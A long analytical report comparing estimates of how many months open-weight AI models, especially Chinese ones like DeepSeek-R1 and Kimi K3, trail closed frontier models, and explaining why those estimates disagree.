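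None of the matches is certain, because the intervals are wide. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon only 15 seconds shorter than DeepSeek-V3's. If that version counts as a match, DeepSeek-V3's lag is 6.2 months instead of 3.4. METR also spent only about one working day finding good settings for each Chinese model, less than for some earlier models, so the estimated lags may be too long.

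In September 2026 Mozilla published a newer estimate, which put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla fitted growth trends to METR's data in what it calls a simplified reproduction. At any given time, closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as those open-weight models could complete.

Mozilla also gives doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones. It would be easy to read these the wrong way round, but the other two figures confirm the order. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models would lengthen their time horizon in 4.4 months by a factor of

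2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74,

which is Mozilla's ratio. With 3.9 months it would be 2.19.

So in this fit, open-weight models are improving faster. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear after about 11 months. What this implies depends on the date to which the 4.4 months apply:

- If they apply to September 2026, open-weight models would catch up in August 2027. But the lag would have been nearly 11 months in May 2025, and METR's data for that month give 5.7.
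- If they apply to November 2025, the date of the last open-weight model that METR had added by May 2026, the lag in May 2025 would have been 6.6 months, which is plausible. But open-weight models would have caught up in September 2026, and nothing else suggests that they did.

The two trends therefore cannot both have been constant since early 2025. The best closed models' time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, open-weight models whose time horizons doubled every 3.9 months would be slowly falling behind.

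The trend for open-weight models also depends on very little data. By May 2026 METR had published time horizons for eight of them: four from DeepSeek, two from Alibaba's Qwen series, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. After adding Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, METR had added eight closed models and no open-weight ones by May 2026.

Mozilla cites the current version of METR's tests, Time Horizon 1.1, which appears to cover even fewer open-weight models. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models for this version and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. According to louismegatron, a forum user who analysed the data in spring 2026, it included no Chinese models. If so, gpt-oss-120b was the only one of the eight open-weight models that the new version could have included. Mozilla may have used later additions or older results, but its doubling time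 for open-weight models is unlikely to be precise.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mozilla already puts Opus 4.6, a closed model, at about 12 hours. Mozilla's 4.4 months is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag on long software tasks, but the forecast implied by its growth rates deserves little confidence.

### Furniture assembly

AI models are generally weaker at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning about text, according to an article from Epoch AI. The institute's test of this skill, published in September 2026, uses 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, the furniture in the photos is deliberately misassembled, and the model has to find the mistakes by comparing it with the instructions.

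The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind. If the best score rose steadily, by about 5 points a month, that lag would mean a gap of about 36 points.

With only 60 photos, chance can affect the result considerably. If each photo counts as one question, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 6.5 points, equivalent to more than a month of progress at that pace. The true uncertainty is probably larger because photos of the same piece of furniture are similar. Such a result would also be compatible with a lag of five or nine months.

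### Are lags in single skills longer?

The gap between open-weight and closed models appears larger in hacking and furniture assembly than in general. Epoch AI's general estimate for early 2026 was four months, while its estimates are six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for furniture assembly.

Much of this difference may come from how Epoch AI measured the lag. Under its stricter matching rule, the general lag was six months, close to both single-skill figures. The hacking estimate also seems to use October as its end date instead of the model's release date, which adds about two months.

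The evidence so far doesn't show that lags in single skills are systematically longer than the general lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model about six months older overall, but in hacking it performed similarly to one only four months older. In METR's data for 2025, two of three models had the same lag on long tasks as in general.

The choice of skills to test could also make such a pattern appear where none exists. Governments measure hacking because it is dangerous, and Epoch AI chose a furniture test because spatial reasoning is hard for models. Nobody has a similar reason to publish a lag for a skill at which open-weight models do well. For example, according to Mozilla's overview, Kimi K3 ranked first when it entered Arena's leaderboard for building websites, so its lag there was zero. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 88.3, compared with 88.8 for GPT-5.6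 Sol.

The same overview includes skills on which open-weight models are far behind. In a test of finding several pieces of information in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. On professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of the overview's figures come from developers, and Mozilla did not choose the skills at random either. But the skills cover a wider range than the hacking and furniture tests, and the gap varies from none to very large.

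## Whether the gap narrowed: from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Commentators have declared the gap nearly closed at least twice, after DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and after Kimi K3 in July 2026. The measurements differ on whether it shrank or grew between those dates.

### How R1 came to look like parity

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models. R1 stoked alarm that China was catching up and briefly sent US share prices down, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.)

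R1 was close to o1 on some measures. It was 5 Arena points behind in Stanford HAI's data, and on Epoch AI's index it matched the full version of o1 a month and a half after that version's release. But the gap of 130 days, or 4.3 months, was also about the lead OpenAI thought it had. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the company had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition.

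The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, gives several reasons why people took R1 for more than it was:

- They compared the computing cost of a single DeepSeek model, about $6 million, with the entire budgets of American laboratories.
- DeepSeek's free app showed the model's reasoning as it worked, which was new to most users.
- R1 came out just before a series of American models. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days later.
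- Training models to reason was still cheap, because laboratories had only begun to scale the method up.
- DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable and fixed some known flaws only in the May version.

Release dates affect both the measured lag and the public impression of it. A developer that skips some testing and releases a model just before its rivals release their next ones has a short lag at release. thezvi judged, rather than calculated, that R1 was really about eight months behind overall, though DeepSeek had matched some key features sooner.

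R1 also looked strong because most closed developers were behind OpenAI too. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert writes that DeepSeek switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 then extended closed models' lead in March and April 2025. DeepSeek's May version of R1 caught up with o1 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but these newer closed models had already passed o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1's lag at release rose from 1.5 months for the January version to 5.7 months for the May version.

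### The trends side by side

| Source | Period | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Arena votes) | May 2023 to March 2026 | Narrows from 174 points to 7 by August 2024, then widens to 49 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2023 to spring 2026 | Smallest around R1, larger since |
| yaroslavvb | 2023 to June 2026 | Longest just before R1, at 9.8 months, then falls to 2.2 in April 2026 and 3.4 in June |
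| Dborin (average of 18 measures) | up to mid-2026 | Flat at just under five months |
| Epoch AI (general index) | January 2023 to May 2026 | Slightly longer, from three months to four |
| SemiAnalysis | 2022 to August 2026 | Time to catch up halves with each era |
| AISI (hacking) | 2025 to July 2026 | Shorter, from six to ten months down to four to seven |
| CAISI | up to April 2026 | Roughly eight months, with no change reported |
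| Raschka | July 2024 to December 2026 | No clear trend, between two and six months |

CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Its text does not say that the gap keeps widening, although a caption in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* attributes that view to CAISI.

CAISI drew one straight line for each country, and the gap in months between them is constant only if the lines are parallel. If the American line were much steeper, the American lead would have grown over the period and no single figure would describe it. The lines may diverge a little, but CAISI's evaluation is not good evidence that the gap widened.

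The investor Tunguz (2026) describes how Arena ratings changed between Stanford HAI's dates. Open-weight and closed models had similar ratings for nearly a year after R1, then closed models pulled ahead with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5. The gap on Arena therefore widened mostly around the start of 2026, much later than on Epoch AI's index.

### Where the comparison starts

DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, has the longest lag in yaroslavvb's series. *How far behind are open models?* shows the smallest gap around R1, which came out 25 days later. The gap therefore tends to appear to have narrowed when measured from V3 but widened when measured from R1.

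The same thing happens within a single series. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was 5.0 months behind on Epoch AI's index. How that compares with the past depends on which earlier release one picks:

| Starting point | Lag then, in months | Change by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, April 2024 | 13.2 | 8.2 shorter |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1.5 | 3.5 longer |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version), May 2025 | 5.7 | 0.7 shorter |
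| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.5 | 2.5 shorter |

R1 is the most tempting starting point because it is the most famous, but it is also an unusually low one.

Public debate has a similar bias because it picks up with each strong Chinese release, when the lag is shortest. thezvi counts ten occasions between R1 and Kimi K3 that could have been taken for another "DeepSeek moment". One was the release of DeepSeek V4. According to CFR, DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, a longer lag than the two months CAISI had inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark figures.

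Changes of test explain some of the remaining disagreement. SemiAnalysis switches tests with each era, and AISI's estimate for 2025 comes from internal tests that may not match those of 2026. But changes of test don't explain why yaroslavvb finds the gap clearly declining and Raschka does not, because each uses one scale throughout. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap widened after R1. Mixing public and private tests does not explain that result, because the public and private curves follow much the same trend.

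Which skills an index tests probably matters more, since Dborin found the lag shrinking in coding but growing on most other measures. An index that includes a lot of coding will show open-weight models catching up, while one with little coding may show them falling further behind. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects that open models will not keep up in every area, which would make this kind of split permanent.

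### Invention, copying and pauses

SemiAnalysis explains the widening and narrowing of the gap as a cycle. A closed laboratory finds a new method, and its next model jumps ahead. Competitors work out the method and use it in their own models, and the gap closes until someone finds another method. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, speeds up the copying.

This fits the reasoning models well. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index until OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024. R1 closed most of the resulting gap four months later.

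It fits the other turning points less well. The gap narrowed in 2023 and 2024 in large part because the best closed models barely improved. SemiAnalysis itself says that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter.

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight score rose by only 0.7 points between Qwen3-235B in July 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. The lag behind closed models grew from 3.3 months to 7.5 months, and it would have grown by about as much even if closed laboratories had made no advances in that time.

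Some advantages are also harder to copy than a method. Tunguz credits the closed models' jump in 2026 partly to the first models trained on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot wrote that open developers had improved quickly at the training that follows the main run, such as reinforcement learning, but had mostly stayed at around one trillion parameters. Moonshot expected the gap to the strongest closed models to keep widening if they continued that way. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was its attempt to avoid this.

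The cycle therefore describes one episode well and partly explains the rest. It doesn't imply that each catch-up will be faster than the last. Reasoning could be copied quickly because it needed little computing power at first, but the next method may take longer to copy.

### Fewer months, more points

A lag in months can shrink while the gap in scores grows. This happens when the frontier speeds up. Suppose the best closed model gains 2 points a month until 1 January and 5 points a month after that:

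| | 1 January | 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed score | 60 | 90 |
| Best open-weight score | 48 | 70 |
| Score gap | 12 points | 20 points |
| When a closed model first had the open-weight score | 1 July of the previous year | 1 March |
| Time lag | 6 months | 4 months |

Open-weight developers have also become faster. They gained 22 points in six months and cut the lag by two months, but their gap in points to the best closed model widened.

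thezvi thinks something like this happened in 2026, writing that there were fewer months between the two groups but "the months are denser now". thezvi applies this to AISI's estimates for hacking and judges that the two lags represent a similar amount of progress.

A rough calculation supports that. The middle of AISI's range was 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for 2026. Suppose that the length of task closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months in the earlier period, as in Mozilla's fit, and every 3.6 months in the later one. The closed models' advantage in task length was then

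2^(8/5.5) ≈ 2.7 times in 2025 and 2^(5.5/3.6) ≈ 2.9 times in 2026.

The doubling times come from software tasks in general and may not hold for hacking. But they show that the gap could have fallen from 8 months to 5.5 without open and closed models getting any closer in what they can do.

### Kimi K3 and the second claim of parity

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim largely on Arena's rankings, where voters had put K3 ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 for text.

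Two days after the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The conventional wisdom had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind. Fedasiuk's main claim was that K3 had cut this to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

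Shen also cites Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which does allow an estimate in weeks. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5, the older of those two, came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. By the usual matching rule, K3 was five weeks behind when it was announced, or almost seven if the gap is measured to the release of its weights.

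The difficulty is that other indexes disagree. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied the same calculations to two of them:

| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's lag | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| When Chinese models catch up, if trends continue | late 2027 | never |

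The ranges run from the next closed model above K3 to the next one below it. Epoch AI had not yet given K3 a score, so scaling01 calculated one from early results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. By the scores Epoch AI had published in May, the low end of that interval corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end to about three months, which is still well above five weeks.

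scaling01 trusts the Epoch index more. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the other index, and K3 was at its best there. On the difficult mathematics of FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks have a similar slant. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 test vision or agents, and none tests long documents or advanced mathematics.

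thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with six as the median guess. One argument for a long lag uses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. K3 still seemed clearly weaker, so a closed model had passed K3's level more than three months earlier. This is sound if one counts a model that only selected partners could use.

thezvi also questions how far to trust K3's benchmark scores. Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than Fable or Sol. thezvi adds that K3's very large size makes up for weaknesses elsewhere, and that Moonshot cannot soon repeat such an increase. thezvi cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's basic training was about eight months behind, and considers the later stages of training closer to the frontier. thezvi is less certain than usual about these judgments because few people had been able to use K3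 yet.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that he is impressed by K3's scores but suspects, because of "some brittleness", that Moonshot tuned the model for them at the expense of general ability. He gives no examples of brittleness in K3. The closest support in the newsletter is AISI's finding that two models from other developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did worse on long hacking tasks than on short ones.

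Clark's employer competes with Moonshot, but the suspicion is plausible. K3's hacking results were far below the frontier, and SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scored higher on their tests. However, K3 placed second on AA-Briefcase, which is evidence against the suspicion because the benchmark's tasks are private. K3 was probably somewhat weaker than its public scores implied, but not weak.

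Lambert's estimate, published in Interconnects, was between Fedasiuk's and thezvi's. Lambert put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine, and called K3 the closest open models had been to the frontier since R1. In coding sessions, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, found K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026 (quoted by thezvi). That is a lag of roughly four to six months.

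### Did Moonshot copy its way to the frontier?

Much of the debate was about distillation, because it affects how the gap is likely to change. A developer that relies on a rival's answers for training can get close to the rival but will find it hard to overtake.

Few of those who examined K3 thought distillation alone explained its results. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results seemed impossible to explain that way, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports similar views from Ball and from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that this leaves much of K3's performance unexplained.

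Moonshot also made its own improvements to K3's architecture, training and data, which it says made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. But Interconnects points out that catching up is cheaper than leading even without distillation, since the leader has already shown what works. Moonshot's own improvements therefore don't yet show that it could move ahead.

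### Kimi K3 against R1

Whether the second moment was closer to parity than the first depends on the measure:

| Lag at release | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (K3 by scaling01) | 1.5 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| thezvi's judgement | about 8 months | at least 4, probably 6 |

The Epoch index is the exception because it matches R1 to the full version of o1 rather than to o1-preview. Whether open-weight models had gained or lost ground by July 2026 therefore depends on which of these two OpenAI models from 2024 R1 is matched to.

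K3 also roughly fitted the trend set by earlier releases. According to thezvi, its unofficial score on the Epoch index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

### From July to December 2026

scaling01 argued in July that American laboratories were holding back stronger models, and that talk of catching up would stop once Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than seven weeks after the K3 announcement. The gap on the Intelligence Index went from 3 points in July to 6 in September, though the firm also revised the index in between.

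Raschka puts K3 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. If Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned and no other open-weight model overtook K3, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the next day cut it to 64 days, and by 3 December it was 93. Two estimates made from this index a day apart that autumn could therefore have put the gap at about six months and about two.

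K3.1 Pro also overtook Fable 5 on this index, about five months after Fable 5's release. scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were almost equally capable, and forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview. If the two models were that close, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in seven months. This is only a loose test because the forecast used a different index, but it suggests that extrapolating a widening trend on one index is no safer than extrapolating a narrowing trend on another.

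The best-supported claim about the gap's direction is that it narrowed a lot between 2023 and the beginning of 2025. Votes, Epoch AI's index and the 17 separate benchmarks all show this. yaroslavvb's series does not, but its early scores are its least reliable.

The evidence since R1 does not support a single trend. Most of the test results are compatible with a gap that grew during 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026, but Arena's votes show nearly the reverse. Claims that catch-up times keep halving, or that the gap keeps widening, each depend on one group's choice of tests and starting points. None of the broad indexes showed an open-weight model clearly ahead of the best closed one at any time up to early December 2026.

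## Why the estimates disagree

The tests and starting points that analysts choose affect whether they find that the gap is growing and how large they estimate it to be, even for a single model with a known release date. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V4 Pro are good examples because so many people have measured them.

### Llama 3.1 405B: level, or 17 months behind

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. These are five of the lags that analysts have given it, or that follow from their data:

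| Estimate | Closed model used | Its release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, time to catch up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | almost 17 |
| Time magazine | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 16.3 |
| Raschka, Progress Index | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, first closed model at that level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, ties count as matches | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | still in the lead | 0 |

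The two longest lags start from closed models that Llama had clearly passed. Llama was 10 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's composite and 3 points above the first version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The 16-month lag is how long people waited for an open-weight model as good as GPT-4, not how long closed models had been at Llama's level.

The estimate of a 16-month wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4 is fairly robust. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within 0.3 points of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in June 2024, and counting that as a match would shorten the wait only to 14.8 months.

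The short lags are more sensitive to small changes in score. In the Epoch AI data from May 2026, Llama has 129.05 points, GPT-4o has 128.91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130.00, and each score is uncertain by several points. If Llama had scored 0.2 points less, it would have been below GPT-4o, and its lag would have been 71 days instead of 33. Llama was below GPT-4o in the October 2025 data, with 128.05 points to GPT-4o's 128.42, so its lag more than halved between the two editions although neither model had changed.

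The estimates also depend on the choice of tests. On SemiAnalysis's tests, GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama scored 86. Llama was therefore at least 71 days behind on those tests, and further behind if GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 86.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months, or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The last column counts from the closed model's release to that date.

| Estimate | Closed model used | Its release | Lag in months |
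|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test results, as CAISI reads them | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 March and 5 February 2026 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 2.2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (V4 Pro did worse) | 29 September 2025 | at least 6.8 |
| CAISI, its own set of tests | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |

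AISI's headline range of four to seven months is not in the table because both ends of it describe GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek's technical report alone has led to three different estimates of the lag. CAISI inferred about two months from the report's test results. The report itself, which Willison quotes, gives "approximately 3 to 6 months", because V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CFR compared V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which it described as roughly half a year old.

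The CAISI and CFR estimates conflict less than they seem to. If V4 Pro was better than GPT-5.2 and worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first closed model at its level came out between 2.1 and 4.4 months before it. CAISI counted from the release of models that V4 Pro had almost matched, while CFR counted from the release of models it had matched or surpassed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* adds that the model feels more than three to six months behind.

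In DeepSeek's report, the leading model also varies by test. According to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a summary of the results, V4 Pro had the best score on two competitive programming tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 57.9, compared with 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The disagreement between yaroslavvb and CAISI is more serious because they rank the same models differently, so no change to the matching rule could reconcile their results. yaroslavvb matches V4 Pro to Sonnet 4.6, the first closed model to score at least as high. Opus 4.6 came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6, so it must have scored lower than V4 Pro on the index yaroslavvb uses. CAISI rates Opus 4.6 above V4 Pro by 199 points, which means about three times the odds of solving a given task.

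### The causes, ranked

The table ranks seven causes by how much they seem to contribute to the differences among 2026 estimates. The order is partly a judgement, because analysts have rarely varied one choice while keeping the others fixed.

| | Cause | Measured size | What makes the lag shorter or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choice of tests | 6 months for V4 Pro, almost 3 for GLM-5.2, about 4 between public and private tests | Familiar public tests shorten it, private and unusual ones lengthen it |
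| 2 | Matching rule | 2 months in Epoch AI's 2026 average, more than 14 for Llama 3.1 405B | Counting ties as matches shortens it, counting from a model already passed lengthens it |
| 3 | Missing models | up to about 4 months | A missing closed model shortens it, a missing open-weight model lengthens it |
| 4 | Date counted to | more than 3 months for Kimi K3 | Counting to today instead of to the release lengthens it |
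| 5 | Averaging window | about 3 months within early 2026 | A window just after a strong open-weight release shortens it |
| 6 | Index version | 1 to 2 months | Either |
| 7 | Hosting and effort settings | not measured in months | Poor hosting of open-weight models lengthens it, running only them at full effort shortens it |

For models from 2024, the matching rule would be the main reason the estimates disagree, because GPT-4's first and last days in the lead were about a year apart. By 2026 new leaders were appearing every few weeks, so the rule mattered less.

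Epoch AI estimates a gap of four months, and CAISI estimates eight. The matching rule accounts for roughly half of the difference, because Epoch AI's estimate rises to six months if statistical ties don't count as matches. The choice of tests and other factors account for the remaining two months or so.

**Missing models.** Epoch AI published the first estimate based on its index on 30 October 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had no score yet, so the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 counted as the best open-weight model. By the index's May 2026 scores, a closed model had first reached R1's level 10.8 months before the estimate was published. Including Qwen3-235B would have cut that lag to 6.5 months.

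Estimates based on the same scores can differ if they average the lag over different weeks. Under the strict matching rule, the lag on Epoch AI's index averaged about 9.0 months from 1 to 26 January 2026 and about 5.7 months from 20 April to 28 May.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag depend on which Artificial Analysis index is used. On the Intelligence Index, the first closed model at K3's level was Claude Fable 5, released 48 days before K3's weights were due. Using the Progress Index, Raschka estimates a lag of 95 days, which suggests that the matching closed model was GPT-5.5. The 47-day difference depends on whether K3 ranks just above or just below GPT-5.5.

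**Effort settings.** In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with it. At the index's usual pace of 13 points a year, that difference equals about four months of progress. More effort doesn't always help, since GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower at high effort than at medium in the same data. The effect also depends on the test. *DeepSeek V4* reports that V4 Pro's score rose from 9.2 to 90.2 on one mathematics test between its lowest and highest settings, but only from 82.9 to 87.5 on MMLU-Pro. Much of this effect should cancel out when an evaluator runs every model at or near its highest setting, as CAISI did.

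**Hosting.** Epoch AI's table shows that some of its results for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 came through Fireworks, an outside hosting company. Nobody has published how many months such hosting adds to the lag, if any.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, think that the software evaluators use makes models look weaker than they are. CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with a simple loop in which the model runs commands until its token budget is used up, but developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert say, for example, that benchmarks suggest models cannot yet port an application to another programming language, although Bun, a tool for JavaScript developers, has moved from Zig to Rust with a million changed lines.

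Better software would probably raise the scores of both open and closed models, so its effect on the gap is unclear. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real performance than Lambert does.

Most estimates reflect several of these causes. The 2.2-month estimate from yaroslavvb is low because it uses mostly public tests and counts the lag to the day of a strong release. The private-test figure in *How far behind are open models?* is high because the tests are private and because a new model adds a data point for every older score level it crosses. Counting ties as matches shortens Epoch AI's four-month estimate, while averaging over the weeks between releases lengthens it.

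### Closed models that the public cannot use

Almost all the estimates compare only released models. Edwards and Emberson think Epoch AI's estimate is probably too small, because closed laboratories sometimes keep their best models private, out of caution or for business reasons. Leaving out unreleased models explains little of the disagreement, because it affects nearly every estimate in the same direction, but it could be one of the largest errors the estimates share.

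Unreleased models affect the score gap and the time lag differently. The score gap depends on how good the best unreleased model is today. In CAISI's July 2026 results for ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best public model listed. It was 36 points behind the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, so including that model nearly doubles the gap.

The time lag depends on when a closed laboratory first had a model as good as the open-weight one. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Adding Mythos Preview to the comparison therefore doesn't change the lag. The lag would be longer if Anthropic or another laboratory had a model that good before Opus 4.6 came out.

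If both developers' delays between finishing a model and releasing it were known, the correction would be simple:

lag in development = lag at release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

SemiAnalysis's figures for the closed developer's delay come to 7.2 months for GPT-4 and 3.7 months for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is based on the assumption that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026.

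The comparison supports SemiAnalysis's argument that longer safety tests don't explain why open-weight models now catch up faster. If the delay between training and release has become shorter, the time to catch up has fallen more when counted from the end of training than when counted from release. But the comparison covers only two models from two companies, and one of the dates is an assumption.

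The same figures also show that the lag at release can leave out several months. Take Kimi K3, whose weights were due on 27 July 2026, and suppose that it was just below Fable 5, as on the Intelligence Index. Its lag then depends on which date counts for Anthropic's model:

- From the public release of Fable 5 on 9 June, it is 1.6 months.
- From the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, it is 3.6 months, if the two models were about equally capable.
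- From the assumed end of training in mid-February, it is 5.3 months, minus however long Moonshot took to release K3 after finishing it.

To measure the lag behind the best *existing* model, an evaluator would need test results for internal models from both closed and open-weight developers, run under the same conditions as the public ones, and the date each model reached its score. The evaluator would also have to decide when a model starts to exist, because a model at the end of its main training run may be much less useful than the product released months later, after further training.

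CAISI, a government institute, has tested Mythos Preview, a restricted model, alongside public ones. But Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, and the July test doesn't show when Anthropic first reached that level of capability. Epoch AI's table of models lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score.

### Do open-weight developers hold models back?

Developers of open-weight models may keep a finished model private for a time, or offer it as a service, before publishing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI count 16 July 2026 as Kimi K3's release date, eleven days before its weights were due. A delay that short hardly affects a lag of several months. How long Moonshot had the finished model before 16 July would matter more, but none of the estimates takes that into account.

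Laboratories can also choose not to publish a model's weights. ChinaTalk describes V4's permissive licence as an exception to Chinese laboratories' recent move away from open releases. For example, Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max only through an API in May 2026.

A company's decision about whether to publish a model's weights can change the measured lag by months. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through an API only. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, which came out 12 days later. The first closed models to reach Muse Spark's score had appeared only two months before it, while the best model that people could download on 8 April was about eight months behind closed models. If Meta had published the weights, the measured lag would have fallen that day from about eight months to about two.

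Open-weight models can therefore lag much further behind than the companies that publish them. Muse Spark should be included when measuring how far OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of their competitors, but not when measuring what anyone can download.

The gap in development is probably larger than the public gap, because closed developers probably hold models longer before releasing them than open developers do. SemiAnalysis's two examples of closed delays are four and seven months, while DeepSeek published R1 as soon as it was usable. Two examples are too few to say how much larger the gap in development is.

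### Mollick's 8 to 12 months and Naam's four

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about using AI, put the lag in coding at 8 to 12 months. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, replied that it was 4 months.

Counting back from June 2026, a gap of 8 to 12 months puts the best open-weight model level with the closed models of June to October 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of four months puts it level with those of February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. The disagreement is about whether a programmer using the best open-weight model had something like Sonnet 4.5 or something like Opus 4.6.

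The coding tests from that period don't settle it:

- On Artificial Analysis's coding index, Dborin found a lag of only one or two months.
- On SemiAnalysis's agentic tests, which also cover web research and customer service, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.
- On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind.

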